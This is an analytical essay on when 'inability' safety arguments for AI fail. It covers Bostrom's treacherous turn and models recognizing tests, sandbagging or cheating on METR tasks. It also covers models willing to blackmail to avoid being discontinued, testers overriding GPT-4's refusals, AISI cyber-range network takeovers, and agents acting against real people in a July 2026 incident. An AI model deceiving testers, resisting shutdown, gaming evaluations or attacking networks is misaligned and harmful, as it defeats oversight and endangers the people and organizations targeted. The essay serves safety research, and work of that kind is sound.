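Goemans and colleagues also concede that the template treats each claim as true or false, although developers will be more confident in some claims than in others. They say the central difficulty is perhaps that a developer can never be sure of having found every relevant risk model. The template covers AI that assists human attackers. Goemans and colleagues left attacks by AI systems acting on their own for later research and called such abilities speculative, less than two years before the break-ins of July 2026.

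An otherwise careful safety argument can fail if it misses a route to harm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examined a safety case that rested partly on the claim that a model could not cause harm by scheming without stealth and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is in a test). The reviewers were surprised that this part of the case did not show that every route to harm requires those two abilities. The complete case fixed this by going through the routes and adding controls, so it no longer relied on inability alone.

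*Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* points out that developers implicitly make an inability argument whenever they cite capability tests to show that a system is safe. Four of the template's seven authors worked at what is now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach the capability threshold, well before any model crosses it, because errors in the tests or the threshold start to matter.

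### How long inability arguments can last

In early 2025 Buck Shlegeris, whose organization Redwood Research studies how to use AI systems that might be untrustworthy, predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year." Transformer published the prediction in *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, where Lawrence Chan, then at the evaluation organization METR, also said that models were reaching the top scores on tests faster and faster.

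A high score does not show that a model is dangerous, because the tests only approximate the real task. But it means the developer can no longer cite low scores as a reason for calling the model safe. The developer could write harder tests, or accept that *a* is no longer small and argue that safeguards or the model's disposition keep it safe.

Later coverage supports the prediction. In February 2026, Transformer's *Going in blind* reported that evaluation techniques could not keep up. By July, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), the industry was already redesigning its measures of cyber skill.

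A separate criticism of the method would hold even if models stopped improving. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares AI safety cases with those in established safety engineering, where engineers start a safety case when they begin to design a system and maintain it until they retire the system. AI developers mostly start theirs when a finished model is ready for release, and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. The paper contrasts this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development. The absence of crashes during testing is only a small part of the argument for their safety.

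They also object that the cyber template supports the claim about new kinds of attack directly with evidence and omits the argument that should explain why the evidence is enough. More broadly, they warn of "paper safety", a safety case that merely rubber-stamps a decision.

The criticism of timing applies well to inability arguments. A release test measures an ability on one day and gives no reason to expect it to stay low. Design decisions could supply such a reason, such as keeping material about dangerous weapons out of the training data. But the comparison with engines is limited, because an engineer can usually explain why a part will hold, while AI developers understand much less about how training produces a model's abilities and so have to rely more on tests. The template also covers more of what happens after release than the criticism suggests, since it includes monitoring, revision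 and an emergency plan.

### The treacherous turn

A developer making an inability argument can at least ignore the system's disposition. Once a system can cause harm, its disposition matters, and a good record from when it was less capable may be misleading.

The best-known version of this worry is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn." In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he imagines years in which AI systems cause occasional accidents through poor judgment. As the software improves, driverless vehicles crash less and military robots hit fewer bystanders, so people conclude from good data that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a sandbox and let it out because it behaves better as they make it more intelligent. Bostrom warns that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet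 when smart, smarter is more dangerous." A weak system with bad goals has reason to cooperate, but it stops once it is strong enough to win.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a shorter version of this argument. A system that revealed goals its developers disliked would prompt them to modify it or shut it down, so revealing those goals early would keep it from achieving them.

The change could be sudden. Suppose a system values a success at 3 points and loses 2 points if an attempt fails, because its developers will retrain it. Trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success, a × (1 − s), is above 2/(3 + 2), or 40%. If safeguards stop half of able attempts, the system makes no attempts while a rises from 1% to 80%, and its developers see a perfect record. Once a passes 80%, the system starts making attempts, and about four in ten succeed. N jumps from zero to many even though ability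 grew smoothly. Safeguards that stopped 99% of able attempts would have deterred this system at every level of ability.

A patient system that judged its chances well would not make twenty hopeless attempts, so the clumsy failures recorded today are some evidence that the systems behind them are not like this. Bostrom anticipates part of this argument. He suggests that a system might malfunction on purpose, in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine the failure draw the wrong lesson and trust its successor more. Such a system would have to care what happens after its own shutdown and predict how engineers will interpret the failure, which is much more than persistent attempts at a payment form require.

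A treacherous turn can also happen without any deception. Bostrom imagines an AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do this only by giving good answers and earning money. Once it can implant electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain, the same goal leads it to do so. The AI was not pretending when it behaved well earlier, but its developers had observed it only in situations where the harmful option was out of reach.

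One objection is that the argument is shielded from evidence, because it makes good behavior compatible with both good and bad intentions. Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a philosophy blog, expected critics to attack the reasoning in that chapter of the book. The objection has some force against anyone who infers bad intentions from good behavior, but Bostrom claims only that conduct under one set of opportunities is poor evidence about conduct under another. Developers can still look for other evidence.

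### Can developers train and test disposition?

The most direct reply to Bostrom is that developers can shape a system's disposition in training and check the result as its ability grows, rather than wait to see what a stronger system will do. In *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 essay, the Anthropic researcher Jan Leike gave evidence that this was working. In tests of several models trained heavily by trial and error, some had deceived their testers, and most had been willing to blackmail people to avoid being discontinued. Anthropic then wrote training examples to counter this sort of behavior, and the rate fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward.

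Anthropic also ran automated audits, in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the outcome. The company's models improved considerably on these audits between May and November 2025, while their abilities also grew.

Gradual progress makes this reply stronger. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, is easier than expected because developers can fail many times and learn from each mistake. On this view, no new model will be so far ahead that a single failure would be decisive, and contained failures are useful as training material. But developers can correct only the failures they see, and a system that waits for a good opportunity to misbehave produces none to correct.

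A good test result is weaker evidence of honesty if the model can tell it is being tested. Suppose a scheming model recognizes a share r of its tests, behaves well in those, and misbehaves in the others, while an honest model behaves well in all of them. If r is 50%, ten good results favor honesty by about 1,000 to 1. If r is 99%, a hundred good results favor it by less than 3 to 1. If r is 100%, no number of good results is evidence of honesty, because a scheming model would pass every test too. The share r plays much the same role here as a did for safeguards.

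The evidence on r is mixed. Leike reports that Anthropic examined its models' internal workings to estimate the effect of test awareness, and that the effect seemed small compared with the improvement in behavior. When the company removed a set of training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more aware of tests, the model became both less aware of them and better behaved. If it had only been pretending to behave well, one would expect its behavior to get worse. Six months later Chan, who had by then left METR, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that models were cheating more and learning when they were under evaluation. Testers then had to guess how a model that knows it is being watched would act elsewhere.

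Disposition also has to improve fast enough to offset rising ability. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that more capable models are also better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. The formula shows how expected harm can rise even as alignment improves. If safeguards stop half of able attempts, 1,000 attempts at a = 1% lead to 5 expected harms. If training then cuts attempts to 100 while a rises to 50%, expected harms rise to 25.

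The same post describes the lack of significant scheming as reassuring, because it means developers can use AI models to monitor other models. It adds that if models became schemers, even measuring their alignment would be hard, because they already know a good deal about their own situation. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* similarly argues that the evidence so far has not ruled out alignment being as difficult as the Apollo program.

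Leike accepts an important part of Bostrom's concern, that success with weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones. Leike describes current alignment work as "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models produce, which audits, training examples and transcript reviews all depend on. Leike proposes building an AI researcher that is about as good as a human at alignment work, while people can still check its output, and having it work on the harder problem of aligning stronger systems. This plan needs trustworthy behavior only from a system at roughly human level, where tests of disposition are still informative. It would fail if the treacherous turn came before that level, or if the system's mistakes were too subtle for its human reviewers to catch.

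## Tests with safeguards removed

The most direct way to measure *a*, the chance that an attempt would cause harm if nothing tried to stop it, is to switch off the safeguards and tell the model to try. With *s* at zero, the share of attempts that succeed is an estimate of *a*. Since no filter or monitor is running, failures come from the model's own limits, poor tools or weak elicitation, meaning testers did too little to draw out the most the model can do.

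Testers usually turn off the model's refusals and the filters that check its output, but the simulated company it attacks may still have passwords, access rules and antivirus software. The result is therefore a value of *a* for one kind of target. The same model may do well against a poorly maintained network and fail against a well-defended one. Testers also tell the model to attack, so the result doesn't show what it would do unprompted.

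### Replication tests on GPT-4 and GPT-4o

By March 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and hand work to copies of itself. In one task the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-job hiring site, to get a CAPTCHA solved. According to *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. This finding was preliminary, because ARC still had to test the final model and train it further itself before it could judge the risk reliably.

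Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) gave a much fuller account later that year in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They studied "autonomous replication and adaptation", a system's ability to make money, spend it on computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and change course when a strategy fails. They deliberately left out a system's ability to steal its own files from its developer, so that the test would still bound the risk if someone leaked the model.

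The team built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude, and gave each of them 12 tasks that they considered easier than real replication. The agents completed 9 of the 48 runs, all on simple tasks such as finding a password in a file system or looking up an election result on Wikipedia. No agent managed to install a small language model on a rented server, although one got partway.

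Both models often refused the less ethical tasks. The testers wanted to measure ability, not willingness, so whenever an agent wrote that it could not complete a task, they replaced that sentence with one saying it would make a plan, then let it continue. In the longest example, they did this ten times, in about 6% of the agent's actions. Without the replacements, that run might have ended in a refusal.

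In one run, with no working safeguards around the model, a GPT-4 agent had to trick a particular student into giving up a university password. The student had agreed to take part, and the testers intercepted all email. The agent researched a different person with the same name and wrote an invitation tailored to that person. It then made an unconvincing copy of the university's login page and tried to rent a place to host it. A security check deterred it from using the first hosting company's site, and on the second site it repeatedly clicked the wrong element until the run ended.

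Other agents also got stuck in loops, invented results and blamed the wrong cause for an error. One had to make its own control program restart after any crash, and tested its solution with a command that would have shut the program down. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their agents were far from autonomous replication, but doubted that these weaknesses would offer lasting protection. Looping and inventing results can depend on the wording of the prompt, and better prompts and tools seemed likely to arrive quickly.

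The released GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than a pre-release version, which hints that further training helps, even though OpenAI had trained it to be more helpful and harmless and had not aimed at replication. The released version could also process several times as much text at once, which may explain some of the improvement.

OpenAI ran its own replication tests on a later model. *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports no successes in 100 trials, although in most of them the model completed individual steps such as logging in to a remote machine. Even if all 100 trials had repeated a single task, zero successes would rule out only a success rate above about 3%, at 95% confidence. The automated grader had passed a few runs, but staff read them and found that the passes were mistakes. In one, the model had set up a web server that looked right from outside but had no language model running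 behind it.

### From puzzles to whole networks

The UK's AISI took a similar approach to cyberattacks. It began with adapted capture-the-flag puzzles. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these were unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for measuring attack skills. Its experts arrange the computers and their weaknesses so that an attacker must complete a long chain of steps.

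A long attack is much harder to complete than any of its individual steps. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the attacker must get each one right the first time. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes about 3% of attacks, while one that succeeds 98% of the time completes about 52%. Real agents can retry, which reduces the effect, but a moderate gain in reliability can still turn a model that almost never finishes into one that often does. As reliability improved, an observer who counted only complete attacks would see almost none and then a sudden jump.

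AISI's 32-step range "The Last Ones" simulates a small, weakly defended company. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to take it over. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. On expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

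The step counts were useful because they showed how close the other models were to finishing the attack. Claude Opus 4.6 had never finished it but was already getting halfway through, so its inability left only a thin margin of safety.

A success rate of 30% also understates what an attacker who can retry could do with such a model. If attempts are independent, ten of them give about a 97% chance of at least one success. Retrying carried no risk on AISI's range, which had no active defenders and did not penalize actions that would set off alarms. In a real company, defenders might notice the first clumsy attempt and block any more.

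OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish the range, according to *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* from The Decoder, a technology news site. AISI saw this as part of a trend in which attack skills come as a by-product of general improvement in programming and autonomy. A developer could therefore shrink the margin without intending to teach a model anything about attacks. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and, The Decoder reported, became the first model to finish both of AISI's ranges. The earlier version had failed on the second, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers there, so the failure was not evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

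Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which collects the public evidence, notes that some people thought the alarm about Mythos was exaggerated because GPT-5.5 did equally well on a range of cyber benchmarks. That is a good argument against treating Mythos as unique, but it isn't reassuring about the inability margin, because it means two companies had models able to take over a weak network.

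### Zero Energy

These results left open whether models could attack well-defended systems. AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate areas for its offices, its administrators and its research. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, administrators work from a dedicated machine, and software on the computers looks for malicious activity. AISI did not plant a way in, as it had in earlier ranges.

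The cyber safeguards of all three models were off. Each model began with a connection to the network but no account on it. AISI gave it the goal of gaining administrator control of the research systems and no further guidance.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | none |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
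| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on this range, so its true success rate is at least 78%, with 95% confidence. GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

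Both successful models did original security research, forming hypotheses about the defenses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. The models spent hours at a time doing little except working out why something had gone wrong. The GPT-4 agents of 2023 mostly failed because they could not do this.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results are the most informative in the table. The model already had some skill, since The Decoder reported that it nearly completed The Last Ones. Zero Energy's defenses stopped it every time, and a security manager at the fictional company could have cited those failures as proof that the network was secure. But the same defenses failed against GPT-6 Astra in every finished run, so they had held only because GPT-5.6 Sol was not skilled enough to get past them.

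AISI found that an error in its network configuration let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the network's outer computers. This weakens the claim that they could have taken over the network as designed. It affects the comparison between models much less, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed.

AISI lists other ways in which the range was easier than a real target. No human or AI responded during the attack. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies now depend on. It is unclear whether that last difference made the range easier, since a real company's many old systems and careless employees may offer more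 ways in.

### How these tests can mislead

A success in such a test is much easier to interpret than a failure. A model that takes over a network has the skill to take over that network. A mistaken grader can record a false success, as with GPT-4o's empty web server, but someone can check the run by hand. A failure might mean that the model lacks the skill, or only that the testers did not bring it out.

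A larger budget often changes the result. AISI capped its runs on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving at the cap. An attacker with a larger budget might have seen more than three successes in ten. AISI also thinks its tests may slightly understate what open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, can do, because it did not tune its setup for them. Even for Zero Energy, it says that better software around the model, a larger budget or a person steering it could improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

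A model may also fail on purpose, or sandbag, and this is a greater concern than it was in 2024 because models have become better at recognizing tests. Sandbagging can't explain GPT-6 Astra's results, because the model succeeded in taking over a network. It could explain a failure like GPT-5.6 Sol's, and failed runs alone can't rule it out. Training a model on the dangerous task itself, as *Safety Cases* recommends, should make sandbagging harder.

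Recognizing a test could also make a model more willing to attack. An agent that believes it is in an exercise has good reason to attack, so a successful run is poor evidence that it has bad intentions or would attack a real company. This matters little when estimating *a*.

Other tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra still lacked some abilities. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding new flaws in real software and hardware. The share of challenges solved rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra at the easy level, from 15% to 30% at the medium level and from 17% to 39% at the hard level. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. Still, these results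 look more like steady improvement than the jump from none to all on Zero Energy. Both results can be right, because taking over a network requires many successes in a row, while a test of separate challenges counts each success.

Testing models without safeguards is risky. AISI tests models with some filters off and sometimes with access to the open internet, so that they can download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one such test in July 2026 in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. These conditions give a cleaner measure of ability but remove protections that capable models require, so testers will need stronger containment as models improve.

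### From test results to release decisions

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework. A model counts as "Critical" for cybersecurity if, with no human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also counts if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish. Zero Energy comes close to a direct test of the second condition.

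Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that on preliminary evidence it "cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". That was enough to end the argument that limited ability had kept AI cyberattacks contained. By the time OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, it had rated that model "Critical". AISI had tested a pre-release version a few days before the launch, and said in December that its results supported the rating for both models.

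OpenAI released the models anyway, so its case for their safety now depends on safeguards. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in one set of tests in which people try to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. It also says it monitors everything an agent does, including its chain of thought, and requires an alignment test before any internal use of the model.

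The formula from the theory section multiplies the share of challenges a model solves by the share of forbidden requests it answers. The product is a crude measure of how often a misuser would succeed, so it gives a rough idea of whether better refusals made up for greater ability.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular, easy challenges | 14% × 41% = 5.7% | 63% × 8.5% = 5.4% |
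| Irregular, hard challenges | 17% × 41% = 7.0% | 39% × 8.5% = 3.3% |
| Zero Energy | 0% × 41% = 0% | 100% × 8.5% = 8.5% |

The risk halves on the hard challenges and barely changes on the easy ones. On Zero Energy it rises from zero to 8.5%, because only the model's inability had kept it at zero, and no refusal rate below 100% could do the same. These figures should not be taken literally, because the refusal tests used different tasks from the other two, a long attack needs many answers rather than one, and a patient misuser can rephrase a request. The table also leaves out OpenAI's monitoring and account limits, which lower the risk. It does show that a company can truthfully report better safeguards and still have a more dangerous product, depending on which targets people care about.

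Anthropic instead paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in late November 2026. A developer that thought its models too weak to do serious damage would have no reason to wait for better filters. OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about whether their safeguards were good enough yet, but neither was still relying on its models being too weak to do serious damage if misused.

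In early 2025, Shlegeris predicted that inability arguments would fail within a year. For cyberattacks, that was roughly right, though a little early. Models began to solve expert-level puzzles in April 2025, and a year later one could take over a weakly defended network. AISI still could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one, so a developer could have made a narrower inability argument about hardened targets until the autumn. Inability arguments about other dangers have lasted longer. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 still relied on the claim that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A model can take over every range AISI has built without showing whether it could do so unnoticed.

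## Trends in task length, autonomy and access

Few harms other than cyberattacks have a series of tests like AISI's ranges, so estimates of how fast the inability margin is shrinking elsewhere have to rely on broader trends. Models are becoming more skilled, so each attempt is more likely to succeed. People are also giving agents more access and running more of them for longer, which creates more opportunities for attempts.

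In the formula N × a × (1 − s), more agents tend to raise N, while greater skill and wider access both raise a. Skill and access can change separately. The agent at the payment form needed both the skill to fill in the form and the card that somebody had left in its folder. The company could remove the card without changing the model, or install a much better model and leave the card there.

### What a time horizon measures

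*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the best-known measure of skill, METR's 50% time horizon. This is the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. A model with a two-hour horizon has roughly even odds on a task that would take a skilled person two hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works, which is usually several times less, or how long anyone could safely leave it unsupervised.

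Task length is a useful measure because, as METR explained in a post about the paper, agents often struggle more to string actions together than to perform any single step. The GPT-4 agents that could not copy themselves in 2023 had the same trouble.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. For most tasks, METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the human time. It then gives a model six runs at each task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is shorter. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them.

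A 50% success rate can hide large differences between tasks of similar length. METR originally estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would therefore help an attacker only with the tasks that had mixed results.

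The relevant success rate also depends on the harm. A thief who can retry freely does well with a model that succeeds half the time. An agent that tries to secretly sabotage its developer's work may get only one chance, because a failed attempt could lead people to examine everything else it has done, so the 99% horizon would be more relevant. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, but it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

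### How fast time horizons have grown

METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January with a larger set of 228 tasks. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of under four minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5, released less than three years later, had a horizon of about 5 hours and 20 minutes. The doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. News coverage, such as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, usually gives the recent rate as a doubling every four months.

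Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who knew the trend well and now works at METR, predicted in mid-January 2026 that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra judged her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

The estimates were also becoming less reliable. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks hard enough for the newest models. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on this set of tasks are unreliable.

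In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that its estimated time horizon depended mostly on how METR counted cheating. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or broke task rules more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gives a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Discarding those attempts gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

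Counting cheating as failure makes sense when measuring useful work, but less so when assessing the inability margin, because many harmful attempts would require something close to getting around the limits of a test environment. The 11.3-hour figure may therefore understate the skills relevant to harmful attempts.

In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks and published its latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America summarizes them in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgment than on coding. They were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations the models designed were useful. Still,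 METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

### How far to trust the trend

The human completion times are one source of error. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it thought would take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis with allowances for this uncertainty. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast the horizons are growing than of how long they are, although the growth estimate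 could also be biased if stronger people were timed on harder tasks.

Multiplying task length by the same factor also does not always increase difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly harder for models than 2-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily with length after that. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models passed through the easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of an hour, and this may explain part of the fast growth since 2023. But the estimates for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 suggest that growth continued at a similar pace in the harder range.

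A larger problem is that METR's original tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents inside OpenAI completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used company data on staff tasks to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1, 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own staff's tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Critics replied that the benchmark index behind the extrapolation may be a poor guide, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the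 other two companies, and that some of the tasks may have been impossible. A gap of more than a hundredfold is still hard to explain away. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found separately that none of six recent models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

Whether this gap is reassuring depends on the harm. Epoch AI found that recent progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. Hacking also gives a clear result, since an agent either gains access to a computer or does not. Covertly sabotaging a research project gives no such signal and requires judgment about what colleagues will find suspicious. This may help explain why inability arguments failed for cyberattacks while Anthropic could still rely on one for covert action.

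### More agents

The number of attempts probably grows with the amount of work agents do, which is growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI based the estimate on chip sales and its own index of how well chips run AI models.

Usage data show the same trend. In the spring and summer of 2026, Anthropic found that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code, had more than doubled since late 2025. Users of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers use agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once.

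Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported OpenAI's estimate that agents do three days of work for every day that its researchers do. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, objected that the figure counts running time and doesn't measure results. That is a good objection to using it as a measure of productivity, but running time is more relevant to the risk of harm. An agent that achieves nothing useful in eight hours has still had eight hours to do something harmful, and a researcher with several sessions open can watch each of them less closely.

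If a developer's training halves the share of runs in which agents attempt something harmful, the number of runs can double without increasing the number of harmful attempts. Epoch AI's 4.6 is therefore an estimate of growth in opportunities, and N could grow much less.

### More access

AI companies now use agents for much of their AI development. Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code, according to The Next Web. An agent that writes code needs permission to read and change files, so this share roughly indicates access as well as skill.

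Anthropic also tested Claude's judgment by having it choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions, according to The Next Web. Claude's choices matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Companies have good reason to delegate more to a model that makes better choices, and an agent that leads a project usually needs access to more files, more computing power and more permissions than one that only answers questions about it.

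These figures don't measure how often people let agents act without approving each step. Coding tools commonly ask for approval before running a command, but many let users turn this off. Doing so removes a safeguard, which lowers s even if the agent gains no skill or access to new files. Companies that make these tools could publish the share of actions that run without approval. A rising share would be a warning that this safeguard is being used less, which benchmark scores don't measure.

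Access may also make agents' skills grow faster, because agents that do AI research help build their successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's main estimate from a study of Anthropic, that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times). METR judged that AI's own contribution to research was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

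### How quickly 1% could become 50%

Suppose 1% of attempts at some harm are capable of causing it today, and this share doubles every four months. It would reach 50% after 5.6 doublings, or just under two years. METR's other doubling times would give different timelines.

| Doubling time | Source of the rate | Time from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | 16 months |
| 4 months | Usual figure in news reports | 23 months |
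| 131 days | METR's trend since 2023 | 24 months |
| 196 days | METR's trend since 2019 | 36 months |

No study has measured the share of real attempts in which the AI was able to succeed, so both the starting share and its doubling are assumptions. The rates in the table are for time horizons, and the share of successes may grow at a different rate.

On the kind of curve METR uses, a model whose 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon has a 1% chance of completing a task about 200 times as long as its 50% horizon. For the model to have a 50% chance at that task, its 50% horizon would have to double 7.7 times, which would take about two years and seven months at four months per doubling.

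On the same curve, Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 12-hour horizon, would have about a 40% chance of completing a 20-hour task. But the model never completed the AISI range that takes an expert about 20 hours. A horizon measured on ordinary software tasks is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can cause a particular harm, and here it overstated the danger.

Access can change the result much faster than skill can. Suppose an agent needs a stored password, which it has in one run out of ten, and enough skill to use it, which it has one time in ten. Then a is 1%. If the company makes the password available in every run, a immediately rises to 10%. The same increase through skill alone would take about thirteen months at four months per doubling. The company can also withdraw the password just as quickly, but it cannot reduce the skill of a model that everyone already uses.

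Expected harms depend on the number of attempts multiplied by the share able to cause harm unless stopped. If attempts grew 4.6 times in a year and the able share doubled three times, expected harms would rise 37-fold. To keep harms level, safeguards that now miss 10% of able attempts could miss only 0.27% a year later. Better training could make the rise in attempts much smaller, but safeguards would still have to improve eightfold to offset the gain in ability.

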